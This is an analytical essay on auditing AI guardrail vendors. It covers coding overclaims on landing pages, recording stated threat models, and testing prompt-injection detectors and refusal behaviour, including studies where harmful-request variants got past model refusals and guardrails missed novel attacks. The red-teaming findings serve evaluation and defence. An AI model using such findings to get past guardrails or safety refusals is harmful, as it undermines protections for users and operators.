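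Certificates can mislead even when they concern the guardrail itself. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove, using secure hardware, that an agent's developer ran a particular guardrail. But the guardrail can still make errors, so "there still exists a gap with true safety". A certificate for the vendor's office procedures is much weaker evidence of safety than such a proof.

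A team should test the checklist before relying on it. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* used criteria adapted from diagnostic reviews and from Boutron's work. Two of the researchers tested a draft on five studies, and the group then dropped two criteria. One was whether a conclusion ignored a high risk of bias, which they found they couldn't judge objectively. That criterion closely resembles the item for which other teams' rates differed about tenfold. Item 8 of the guardrail checklist looks most likely to fail in the same way, because two coders may disagree about what counts as "far". A fixed rule would help, such as requiring the limitation to appear on the same page as the claim.

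### Severity levels

The medical grades rate spin as less severe when the claim is hedged. Marketing departments would quickly learn to add words such as "may" to get a better grade, so the levels proposed here ignore those words. For each overclaim, the coder checks whether the same page gives the test result behind the claim and whether it states the specific limit that the claim goes beyond, such as "We tested only English email". A general caveat such as "results may vary" does not count.

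- High: the page gives neither the result nor the limit.
- Moderate: the page gives one of them.
- Low: the page gives both, but its wording or emphasis still suggests more protection than the evidence supports.

Regardless of these rules, an unsupported claim is always rated high if it encourages buyers to give an AI system more access or less supervision. Such a claim is similar to recommending a treatment without evidence, which the Cochrane members rated the most severe type of spin in abstracts.

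Nobody has tested these levels. Andaur Navarro and colleagues stress that their framework is not a scoring tool, and they leave developing a severity score to future research.

### A coded page

Suppose Mossgate's vendor releases a second version, with a new landing page. The page and its figures are again invented.

> Mossgate 2 puts an end to hijacked payments! It prevents prompt injection. It caught 96% of attacks in our tests, and outside experts could not get past it. It protects assistants built on any model, in any language, so yours can pay invoices unattended. An independent auditor has certified how we handle customer data. Mossgate covers attacks by outsiders who hide instructions in content your assistant reads.

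The evaluation report repeats the old email results: Mossgate caught 480 of 500 attacks and flagged 2% of ordinary messages. It adds a test in which Mossgate caught 252 of 400 web pages with hidden instructions, or 63%. The outside experts spent two days attacking one email assistant, built on one model. All the test material was in English, and no test involved payments. The vendor mentions on page 19 of the manual that it has not tested other languages.

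| Words on the page | What the evidence shows | Checklist item | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No more hijacked payments" | No test involved payments | Untested threat | High |
| "prevents prompt injection" | It caught 96% of attacks in email and 63% on web pages | "Prevents" for "detects some" | Moderate |
| "caught 96% of attacks in our tests" | True only of email; the page omits the web result and the false positives | Favourable benchmark; omitted false positives | Moderate |
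| "outside experts could not get past it" | Two days, one email assistant | No attack found | Moderate |
| "any model, in any language" | One model, English only; the language limit is in the manual | Extended results; distant limitation | High |
| "can pay invoices unattended" | No test involved payments | Extended results | High |
| "certified how we handle customer data" | True, but irrelevant to prompt injection | Certificate as evidence | Low |
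| "covers outsiders who hide instructions" | Matches the attacks in the tests | None | None |

Across both tests, Mossgate caught 732 of 900 attacks, or 81%, so the page's claim depends heavily on the phrase "in our tests". The claim about outside experts gets a moderate grade because the page reports the outcome but omits how little the experts tried. The certificate claim gets a low grade because it accurately states what the auditor examined and is misleading only because it appears in a list of security claims.

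The second row's grade is the most debatable. It is moderate because the page gives the 96% immediately after the claim, so a reader can see that some attacks get through. A stricter coder could grade it high, arguing that a claim about prompt injection in general should also reflect the 63%, which the page leaves out. A team would have to settle this in its codebook before coding real products.

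The vendor could fix most of the page without changing the tool by using two sentences that don't overclaim: "Mossgate flagged 96% of hidden instructions in English emails, 63% of those on English web pages, and 2% of ordinary emails. We have not tested it with other languages or with payments."

If the vendor had published no evaluation report, most of the rows in the table would change from confirmed to unverified, and a secretive vendor would have fewer confirmed overclaims than an open one. Coders should always publish the confirmed and unverified counts side by side, or vendors will look better in the survey for disclosing nothing.

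### Where the analogy fails

Researchers name a trial's primary outcome in advance, but vendors rarely do this for their main test. A vendor can run ten sets of attacks, publish the best result and write the threat model to fit it. Only tests by outsiders can detect this, because the documents will agree with each other and the checklist won't show that anything was left out.

Guardrails also have no equivalent of the 0.05 threshold, which coders of medical trials use to tell whether a trial's main result was negative. Catching 96% of attacks might be enough for a chatbot whose worst failure is a rude reply. The same rate might be too low for an assistant that makes payments, because 40 of every 1,000 attacks would get through. Coders therefore use the checklist to compare sentences with results, not to judge whether a tool is good enough.

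Statistics are of limited help here. The 95% confidence interval for 480 out of 500 is about 94% to 97%, but it describes only how Mossgate would do on more emails of the same kind. On web pages, the rate was 63%. An interval is still worth having, and authors often omit it. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found that 80% of the papers they surveyed gave no clear indication of how much the measurements varied.

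A vendor can rewrite a landing page without notice, whereas a journal article changes after publication only through formal corrections. Coders therefore need to save dated copies of every document and record the product version. The version number may not be enough if the tool depends on another company's AI model. Evertz and colleagues point out that a single model name can refer to different internal versions over time, and they recommend recording the exact snapshot or the date of access.

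People also read advertising differently from research. A doctor expects the conclusion of an abstract to follow from the results, while a buyer expects a slogan to exaggerate and may discount it, so the same words could mislead buyers less. But buyers may be as easily swayed as the lay readers in Boutron's experiments with news stories. Until someone runs a similar experiment with buyers, the severity levels describe how far a page's claims depart from its evidence, not how much harm they do.

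Finally, software documents contain kinds of statements that medical checklists don't anticipate. In *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract*, Prechelt, Montgomery and colleagues said they did not use the medical methods partly because spin in their field takes varied forms. They did not measure that variety, because they coded their 362 abstracts for structure and clarity rather than spin.

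Their data make the point plausible. In abstracts about a new tool, typically 14% to 33% of the words describe the design and only 10% to 22% report results. And 62% of all the abstracts had no conclusion, so a coder comparing conclusions with results would often have had nothing to compare. The team also needed a code for sentences that sound like findings but don't come from a study, such as "This enables highly accurate code completion." They used it only 29 times, but it might apply to half the sentences on a landing page.

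In 39 abstracts (11%), the coders could not agree on a sentence's role even after discussion, so they kept both readings. For their more subjective judgements, they reported a range instead of forcing agreement. Both coders found a useful detail missing in 44% of the abstracts, and at least one did in 66%. A survey of guardrail pages could report its overclaims the same way.

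## Reading the stated threat model and recording what is missing

A tester can't tell whether a guardrail has failed without knowing what its vendor promised to protect. If users talk their own assistant into misbehaving, Mossgate's vendor can fairly reply that it had declared such users out of scope. Before anyone runs a test, coders therefore need to fill in a short form from the vendor's documents, recording what the documents leave out as carefully as what they state.

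### The extraction form

The form proposed here has seven fields. The entries on the right come from Mossgate's first landing page.

| Field | What the coder looks for | Mossgate |
|---|---|---|
| Asset protected | What an attacker could steal, damage or misuse | None found |
| Attacker | Who the vendor expects to attack | Outsiders |
| Access and knowledge | What attackers can reach, and what they know about the tool | They can write content the assistant reads; knowledge: none found |
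| Route of attack | Where the attack enters | Email, web pages, shared documents |
| Property promised | What the tool does about the attack, in the vendor's words | "stops prompt injection" |
| Required configuration | What the customer must set up | "two lines of code" |
| Exclusions | What the vendor leaves out | Users who attack their own assistant |

Because the vendor names no asset, a tester has to guess whether a leaked file counts as a failure or whether only a stolen payment does. The vendor also doesn't state how much the attacker knows about Mossgate. Someone who can buy it and practise against it will probably get past it more often than someone who has never heard of it, so the vendor's 96% may hold only for attackers who don't know the tool.

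Coders should copy the promised property word for word. Zhao examines six claims that companies often make about their agents, including "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof". An auditor can find out whether someone has altered a log by checking its signatures against a copy that another party holds, but Zhao lists "tamper-proof" as unattainable. A coder who changed the phrase to "tamper-evident" would remove the overclaim from the record before anyone could measure it.

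### Two vendors' documents

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks an agent's actions against rules the customer writes. The entries below come from two Microsoft pages, *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* (copy of 7 June 2026) and *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* (copy of 18 May 2026). Lakera sells a guardrail that screens the text going into and out of AI systems. Its *Security Framework Coverage* (copy of 26 October 2026) matches the product against public lists of AI security risks. All three pages are undated, so the dates given are those of the copies.

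| Field | Microsoft | Lakera |
|---|---|---|
| Asset protected | No list of assets; the threats concern secrets, personal data, policies, audit logs and software releases | No list of assets; the risks concern sensitive data, system prompts and agents' tools |
| Attacker | Malicious agents posing as trusted ones; people who supply harmful prompts; impostors using the project's name | None found |
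| Access and knowledge | Access at four boundaries, such as the one between agent and tool; knowledge: none found in the threat model | Access to user input, tool responses and other untrusted content; knowledge: none found |
| Route of attack | Prompts, retrieved text, memory, tool calls, messages between agents, settings files, software releases | User input, tool responses, tool descriptions, retrieved text, messages between agents |
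| Property promised | "Deterministic policy evaluation before action execution" | "screens" content for prompt injection; "flags" risky set-ups |
| Required configuration | Load policies and use strict mode; with no policies loaded, the toolkit allows every action | Send content through Lakera's interface; separate instructions from data; restrict permissions |
| Exclusions | Detecting indirect prompt injection; harmful sequences of permitted actions; physical machines | Identity controls between agents; built-in integration with agent platforms, still on the roadmap |

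Microsoft's limitations page is the clearest about what a product doesn't do. It opens with "Transparency is a feature" and lists things the toolkit will miss. Lakera is also careful, using modest verbs and a table column that sets out what remains the customer's job. But neither Lakera's table nor Microsoft's threat model gives a detection rate, so a buyer learns which attacks each product addresses but not what share it catches.

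The configuration field needs the most space, because the documentation can be accurate even when a customer's setup lacks the protection it describes. For its separate Agent Framework, Microsoft tells developers to treat text from users, tools and the model itself as untrusted, and to keep it out of the system message, which shapes the model's behaviour most directly. A developer who puts such text there gets weaker protection than Microsoft described.

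### When documents disagree

Microsoft lists prompt injection in its threat model as a threat that all four parts of the toolkit address. On the limitations page, it states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. These two statements may contradict each other.

Most of the threat model's entries are consistent with the limitations page's statement about injection. The toolkit can block a forbidden action whatever prompted the agent to attempt it, so it can limit the damage from an injection it did not detect. The entry "Prompt, tool-input, and context sanitization" is harder to reconcile, because a reader could easily take it to mean that the toolkit finds and removes hidden instructions. The threat model's list of residual risks refers readers to five sections of the limitations page, but not to the first section, which contains the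 statement about injection.

When two documents conflict, a coder should first check whether they describe the same version of the tool, and then whether they promise the same property. If they do, the coder should record both statements, each with its date and location, rather than average them into a moderate claim that nobody made. The broader statement should be coded as the claim, since buyers may rely on it, and the narrower one as the vendor's own evidence against it.

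Launch announcements need the same treatment. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes governance as "a pip install and a few lines of configuration away". The toolkit's threat model includes a warning that importing the software without configuring any policies creates a false "governed" status. The two statements are compatible only if the customer's few lines of configuration set the right policies.

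Contradictions aren't always a sign of bad faith. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards in the findings, but only two in a case study a few pages later.

### Choosing products and saving pages

The Index doesn't provide a sample of safety tools. Staufer and colleagues included only products that people can use without software engineering skills, which rules out agent frameworks, and most guardrails aren't agents. A survey team would have to build its own list from several directories, fix a cut-off date and write down its entry rules before anyone reads a landing page. One workable plan is to take the 20 most-used products, draw another 20 at random from the rest, and report the two groups separately. The team should keep products that have no threat model, even though there is nothing to code, because dropping them would remove the vendors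 that disclose the least.

Besides the dated copy and the product version, the coder should log each page's address, its country edition, and any dates of publication and revision. Microsoft published its launch post on 2 April 2026 and had revised it by 6 May. The 18 May and 7 June copies of its threat model link to different files for the comparison with a public list of agent risks. That edit looks trivial, but the coder needs both copies to check.

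In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Damien Charlotin, who studies invented citations in court filings, checked whether vendors had once promised tools free of hallucinations, meaning made-up facts or cases, and later backed away. He compared their current marketing with old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. His dividing line was the 2024 release of a Stanford test of legal research tools, later published in a journal as *Hallucination-Free* (2025). He considers the test's results outdated, but after its release vendors could no longer easily say they didn't know about the problem.

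His most striking case is LexisNexis. In spring 2024 the company published a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It has since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title and removed the opening paragraph, while keeping the post at the same address. The Australian edition still has the original title and paragraph, which is why the form needs a line for the country. One party in a US case had quoted that paragraph to explain why they relied on the tool, and the attorney was later fined $3,500.

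Charlotin found that his suspicion was only partly right. Most vendors had overclaimed and then retreated, at least implicitly, but the main ones had been more cautious than he expected. Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoids hallucinations but told lawyers in the same piece to check the sources. Harvey published its hallucination rate and seems never to have promised perfection. Legora had too few archived pages to judge, so a team that wants a record of guardrail claims should start saving pages now.

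Charlotin's study has no coding form or second coder, and he picked the vendors himself. It covers only written web marketing. He suspects that sales and training staff made bolder promises, and he quotes a lawyer whose firm had received assurances about safeguards in training sessions.

### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 30 agents: 12 chat assistants with tools, five browser agents and 13 business platforms. They used AI search tools to find 95 candidates, checked these against earlier lists and discussed them with two experts on Chinese products. To qualify, an agent had to be able to work with some independence, change things through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be public, and either popular or made by a large or prominent developer.

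The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 entries. Seven authors divided the fields by expertise, so one person judged each topic across all the agents. At least one colleague reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. Those discrepancies were under 3% of entries, but this rate isn't comparable with the kappas in spin research, because a reviewer who starts from a colleague's answer is more likely to agree with it. The team then had a language model search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

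On 12 December 2025 the team sent the draft entries to the developers and gave them four weeks to correct mistakes. By publication 23% had responded in some form, and only four of 30 had sent substantive comments. An uncorrected blank might mean that the developer had nothing to add or that it did not reply over the holidays.

Staufer and colleagues reviewed documents, websites and demos. They did not test the agents, and for open-source products they read the documentation but not the code.

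| What they found in public documents | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Documented sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off environment | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A reward or reporting scheme for security flaws | 18 |
| Known security incidents or reported concerns | 8 |

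Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were blank. By subtraction, 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%) were blank, so developers disclosed much more about prices, features and corporate structure than about safety. Business platforms had the highest share of safety blanks (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandboxing.

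The figure of 135 needs a small correction because one of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and Staufer and colleagues found incidents or concerns for only eight agents. Up to 22 of the blanks may therefore mean that nobody has reported a problem. Without that field, at least 113 of 210 entries would still be blank (54%), so the overall finding holds. Individual agents' scores are less reliable. For example, Manus has information in only one safety field, presumably the incident field, since it is among the eight agents with a reported incident.

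### Model cards and evidence checks

A model card is a developer's public summary of an AI model's uses, test results and limits. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 had safety-specific fields, and 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. However, Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without any account of how the developer tested the model or when it fails.

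Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, separated such warnings from real information by coding each topic as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. Of the 100 cards they read, more than 90% covered the model's architecture and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names and put usage information under 97 different headings, so a coder who searches only for "threat model" or "limitations" will miss a lot.

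Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models. The widest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the documentation lost 148 of a possible 200 points across the 50 models.

How far the coder searches can change the result as much as what the vendor wrote. Chae and colleagues left out the usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would have raised the share of models with a usage policy from 21.2% to about 40%. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of 26 model cards for 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, examines search depth directly by comparing the cards alone with what coders find when they follow the cards' references.

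Both teams found that documentation depends heavily on who made the model. In *ES-Trace*, disclosure was largely the same within a family of models. In the larger audit, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance vocabulary a card contained. A survey team would therefore learn much less from ten guardrails from one vendor than from ten from different vendors.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, looked for a single safeguard, which they call an evidence gate, in the public documentation of 12 agent systems. An evidence gate accepts a task as finished only when the record contains proof that a program can check, such as a passing software test. Without an evidence gate, the agent's own report that it has finished is enough.

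They found a documented gate in two of the 12 systems and a partial one in four. One of the two is OSWorld, a benchmark, so GitHub's Copilot coding agent is the only one of the 11 products with a full documented gate. That gate largely depends on tests that the customer's developers have set up. Eleven of the 12 systems record the output of tools and nine record changes to files, which a gate could use, but most vendors leave it to the user to check these records.

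### Coding silence

Ng and colleagues scored vendors' public documentation, not their internal systems, but six rows of their table have a plain "no" under evidence gates. A reader can't tell whether those vendors have no gate or haven't described one. A form for safety tools should separate four answers: stated, confirmed absent, none found, and not applicable. Each "none found" needs a record of where and when the coder searched. While they worked, Staufer and colleagues also used "UNSURE" for information that might exist somewhere, which is useful for marking what a colleague should check again.

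Recording omissions and overclaims in separate columns also helps buyers, who should discount an overclaim but ask the vendor about an omission. If a single score combined the two, a vendor could improve it by replacing omissions with exaggerations.

A blank entry is poor evidence that a protection is missing. The vendor may have run tests and kept the results private, for commercial or other reasons. HubSpot, for example, discloses that its Breeze agents underwent a security test but doesn't give the method or results. The information may also exist in a language the coders don't read. Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for only one of five agents from companies incorporated in China, and they caution that the others may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which includes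 an audit of documentation for 14 image and video generators, also warns that "absence of documentation should not be interpreted as absence of safety measures".

A coder can change "none found" to "confirmed absent" only on positive evidence, such as a product inspection that finds the feature missing or a vendor's statement that it is missing. Microsoft, for example, makes such a statement about detecting indirect prompt injection.

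## Testing how much protection a tool delivers

Once coders have copied out a vendor's claims about a product, testers can check whether they are true. Before running any tests, the testers have to decide which results would show that a claim is false.

### Turning a claim into a test

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) examines claims about self-harm, violent content and bias in the system cards of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Software pulled out 178 candidate sentences. Three researchers read them all and kept 56 as safety claims.

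The researchers then considered whether anyone could check each of the 56 claims by sending the model prompts and reading its replies. They found that 29 could be checked this way. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat, six concerned a single component, such as a guardrail, in isolation, and three were too vague for any reply to settle. The researchers couldn't check the six because they had access only to the finished model. But someone who buys Mossgate can send text straight to it and see whether it raises an alarm.

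Testing a claim requires a rule for judging the model's replies. Moshood and colleagues counted it as evidence against a claim that a model refuses harmful requests if the model refused one such request but complied with a variant of it. This rule suited only 11 of the 29 claims. One of the other 18 was that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so compliance would confirm it.

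The team sent two models 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and both models refused more than 95% of them. The team then sent both models 1,836 variants of the requests. Three AI classifiers voted on every reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with the variant. The team read all 312 and confirmed 19. In 159 cases the variant no longer had the harmful intent of the original, in 94 the model had not complied, and the team could not settle the remaining 40. Across all 3,417 replies to variants of refused requests, relying on the classifiers alone would have given a failure rate of 9%, while the confirmed rate was 0.6%.

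The true rate may be somewhat higher, because nobody read the replies that the classifiers had passed. The researchers also found these judgements hard. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.56 on whether a flagged case was a real failure and 0.46 on whether refusal was the right rule for a claim, both lower than the figures the spin researchers reported.

The 19 failures contradicted six of the nine refusal claims that the benchmark could test. One of the six contradictions is debatable. The claim that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" comes from a passage about Claude's results on a question-answering test for bias. The team treated it as a promise about everything the model writes and found a reply that broke it, but the claim might well be true as a description of that one test. Testers therefore have to interpret claims, just as coders do.

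SORRY-Bench had no suitable prompt for 12 of the 29 testable claims. A model could pass the benchmark without being tested on those claims, even though the benchmark covers the same broad topics.

The same steps work for the second Mossgate landing page.

| Claim | Test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "prevents prompt injection" | Plant instructions in emails, web pages and documents | One attack that gets through and works |
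| "caught 96% of attacks in our tests" | Repeat the email test with fresh attacks | A detection rate clearly below 96% |
| "any model, in any language" | Repeat the test with other models and languages | A model or language with little protection |
| "can pay invoices unattended" | Connect an assistant to a dummy bank account | One payment that the attacker wanted |
| "certified how we handle customer data" | None; read the certificate | A certificate that covers something else |

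A single failure refutes "prevents", but testing a claimed percentage requires a decent sample. If testers plant 200 new attacks and Mossgate catches 188, its detection rate is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 97%. That interval includes the vendor's 96%, so the testers can't call that figure wrong on this evidence. If they find no failures, they should follow Moshood and colleagues and write "no counterexample observed", because tests cover only some of what could happen and any firm guarantee has to come from the tool's design.

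### Most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 emails and documents, of which 100 are malicious. Its guardrail has a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 2%, which both sound excellent. It catches 98 of the 100 attacks but also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless items. Fewer than 5% of its 2,096 alarms are real, so the staff who review them will see about 20 false alarms for every true one. After a week, they may well start releasing flagged items without reading them.

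Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and it depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the 100,000 items were malicious, the same guardrail would raise 9,800 true alarms and 1,800 false ones, for a precision of 84%. Attacks are usually far more common in test sets than in an inbox, so a buyer learns very little from precision measured on those sets.

*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports figures for one prompt-injection detector, Gate, at two operating points, using 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets. The last three rows of the table below apply the paper's rates to the 100,000 items above, which include 100 attacks.

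| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Precision on the test set | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| F1 on the test set | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| True alarms | 95 | 99 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,196 |
| Precision | 9% | 2% |

F1 is a popular score that combines precision and detection rate, with a maximum of 100%. Here it favours the lower threshold because attacks made up most of the test set (about 73%, judging by the score Goehausen and Sousa give for flagging everything). On the company's mail, the lower threshold would catch three or four more attacks but raise about 3,200 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile if each attack could empty a bank account, but a buyer can't judge that from F1.

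### Comparing tools at equal false positive rates

Two vendors' detection rates are comparable only if their tools run at similar false positive rates. Where a rival tool has a published false positive rate on a dataset, Goehausen and Sousa adjust Gate's threshold to match that rate on the same dataset, then compare the scores.

Comparing tools at the same false positive rate can reverse a result. On a dataset called ilion-bench, Gate had an F1 of 74.6% at its usual threshold, while Lakera Guard, whose documentation the previous section examined, had 80.9%. But Lakera Guard's false positive rate was 29.5%. When Goehausen and Sousa adjusted Gate's threshold to match that rate, its F1 rose to 83.9%. Neither product would be much use at that rate, since each would hold up nearly a third of harmless messages.

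The method is worth copying, but the results call for caution because the two authors compare their own product, Gate, with its competitors. Gate beats Lakera Guard in all seven comparisons, but only two of those are truly matched. For three others, the authors had no false positive rate for Lakera Guard and assumed 1%. The last two datasets contain only harmless text, so there was no detection to compare, and the authors used Gate's ordinary threshold. They clearly mark all five of these rows.

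Gate had also trained on other samples from the same datasets, an advantage that no threshold can remove. The figures for Lakera Guard come from other people's papers and apply to whichever version those people tested. The ilion-bench figure comes from the developer of a third competing product. Goehausen and Sousa chose the matched thresholds on the same samples they then scored, which they admit slightly favors Gate.

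Their comparison also shows how much a false positive rate can vary between tests. The published rates for Lakera Guard are 0.7% on one dataset, about 12% and 17% on the two harmless datasets, and 29.5% on ilion-bench. Lakera advertises rates as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, which Goehausen and Sousa trace to an internal benchmark and to tuning for each customer. All of these figures could be accurate, so a company that wants to know how much of its own mail a guardrail would block has to test the guardrail on some of that mail.

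### Old prompts and new ones

Public benchmarks are on the internet, where AI developers gather training data, so a guardrail may have been trained on the test questions. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated guardrail may classify the test questions correctly without being able to classify new ones.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 newly written. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that buyers should judge guardrails mainly by their performance on unfamiliar prompts.

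Those falls in accuracy are partly misleading, because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts (38%) are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones (7%). A guardrail that never flagged a prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns below exclude the harmless prompts, using Young's totals. They are ranges because Young doesn't report how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts.

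| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B, from Meta, lost 26 points of accuracy while catching about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. It passes nearly everything, so its accuracy is higher when more of the prompts are harmless. The small drop for Granite-Guardian also seems to come mostly from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Its consistency is little reason to recommend it, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misclassified a third of the harmless ones.

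Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten harmful prompts from public benchmarks, but only about one in three of the new ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but the new prompts also differ in kind. Most of the public benchmark prompts that Young quotes ask for something plainly harmful, while many of the new ones look like ordinary requests. Young wrote the new prompts to be hard to catch, and the error rate across all the models was 96.8% on one group of 28 new prompts.

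Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One sample asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Young's counts imply that a guardrail should have refused it, but many parents would want it answered. The strong agreement between the people who labelled the prompts (a kappa of 0.89) doesn't show that the labels are correct.

The two weaker models' detection rates held steady, which is slight evidence against the new prompts being harder for every guardrail. But these models already missed half or more of the public prompts, so their rates had less room to fall. The difference between the two kinds of prompts probably explains a good part of the fall, and Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still missed two thirds of them, contamination would be the likelier explanation.

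*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper fall. Most of its authors work for Quickium Technology, which built the detector of the same name. A rival detector, protectai-v2, scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on the authors' own set of 50 prompts but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The authors take this as evidence of memorization.

There are at least two reasons to doubt it. Neves and colleagues had a language model write the 50 prompts, so protectai-v2 may have been trained on similar attacks but probably not on those exact texts. The 200 prompts also test something different. The JailbreakBench samples that Young prints are plain requests for harmful content, such as a defamatory article. A detector built to catch attempts to override an assistant's instructions could reasonably let these through, because they contain no such attempt.

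protectai-v2's F1 of zero also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues describe it as the detector's best F1 at any threshold, but this can't be right, because half of the 200 prompts are harmful and a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a single threshold at which the detector flagged almost nothing. GuardNet itself scored 0.714, only a little better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. It had scored 0.92 on the 50 prompts, using the threshold its makers had found worked best on those same prompts.

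A score can also change when testers change what they count as unsafe. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) retested ShieldAgent, a model that other researchers had trained to judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions are safe. Its accuracy ranged from 76.5% to 85.1% across five datasets, and an appendix discusses disparities in its performance.

Two of the five datasets contain the same 1,476 records, but people labelled the ambiguous cases strictly in one and leniently in the other. ShieldAgent scored higher than GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, under the strict labels (84.5% to 78.2%) but lower under the lenient ones (76.5% to 90.0%). Luo and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since they were comparing ShieldAgent with their own system.

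All these tests used fixed lists of prompts or records, and defences tested only against fixed attacks can look much stronger than they are.

### Tests that exaggerate the danger

To test an agent, the tester needs a list of prompts and a harness, which is software that sets up a simulated mailbox or database, runs the agent and scores what it does. Mistakes in the harness can make a good product score poorly.

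Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for prompt injection, which the paper doesn't name, and found four defects.

| What the harness did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Failed to deliver most of the planted instructions | 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, but all 43 counted as trials |
| Counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use | An attack success rate of 21.7% instead of 1.2% |
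| Blamed the defence for missing files and for the model's own failures | 10.3% of harmless tasks wrongly blocked instead of 6.7% |
| Kept no record of individual runs | Nobody could find the other three defects from the published figures |

According to Shaw, three of the four exaggerated the risk or blamed a defence for a loss of usefulness it hadn't caused. The second did the most damage. If a user asks an agent to look something up in a database that an attacker also wants it to query, the harness records a successful attack even when the agent ignores the attacker and does the user's lookup. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by what the agent had actually done with its tools, 53 verdicts changed.

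The first defect could just as easily have made a product look more protective than it was, since an attack that never reaches the agent can't succeed. It raised the figures here only because the harness also counted ordinary tool use as a successful attack.

One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. In the corrected harness, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model read the planted instructions in 41 of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old harness mostly repeated one crude attack and the new one delivered 43 subtler ones. Zero out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Shaw claims only that there is no longer evidence for the old figure, not that the model is safe.

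Testers can catch some of these mistakes by running everything once with the guardrail switched off. The old harness reported many wrongly blocked tasks even when the agent had no defence that could block them. The same run shows whether a guardrail has any room to help. In Shaw's corrected harness, an undefended GPT-5.6 model fell for one attack in 43, so no guardrail could show a convincing improvement. Shaw calculates that a tester needs 62 attacks with the defence and 62 without it to reliably detect even a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 35%.

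### Details that change the verdict

A harness with no obvious bug can still produce different results from one run to the next. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark, on seven agents, changing only a random number that the programming language sets when it starts. Up to 17% of an agent's verdicts flipped between "attack succeeded" and "attack failed". The overall attack success rate moved by no more than five points because most of the flips cancelled out.

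The number mattered because it changed the order in which the harness listed the agent's tools. When Bounite and Iklassov set the order themselves and kept the agent and the attacks the same, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 29.5% with one order and 48.2% with another.

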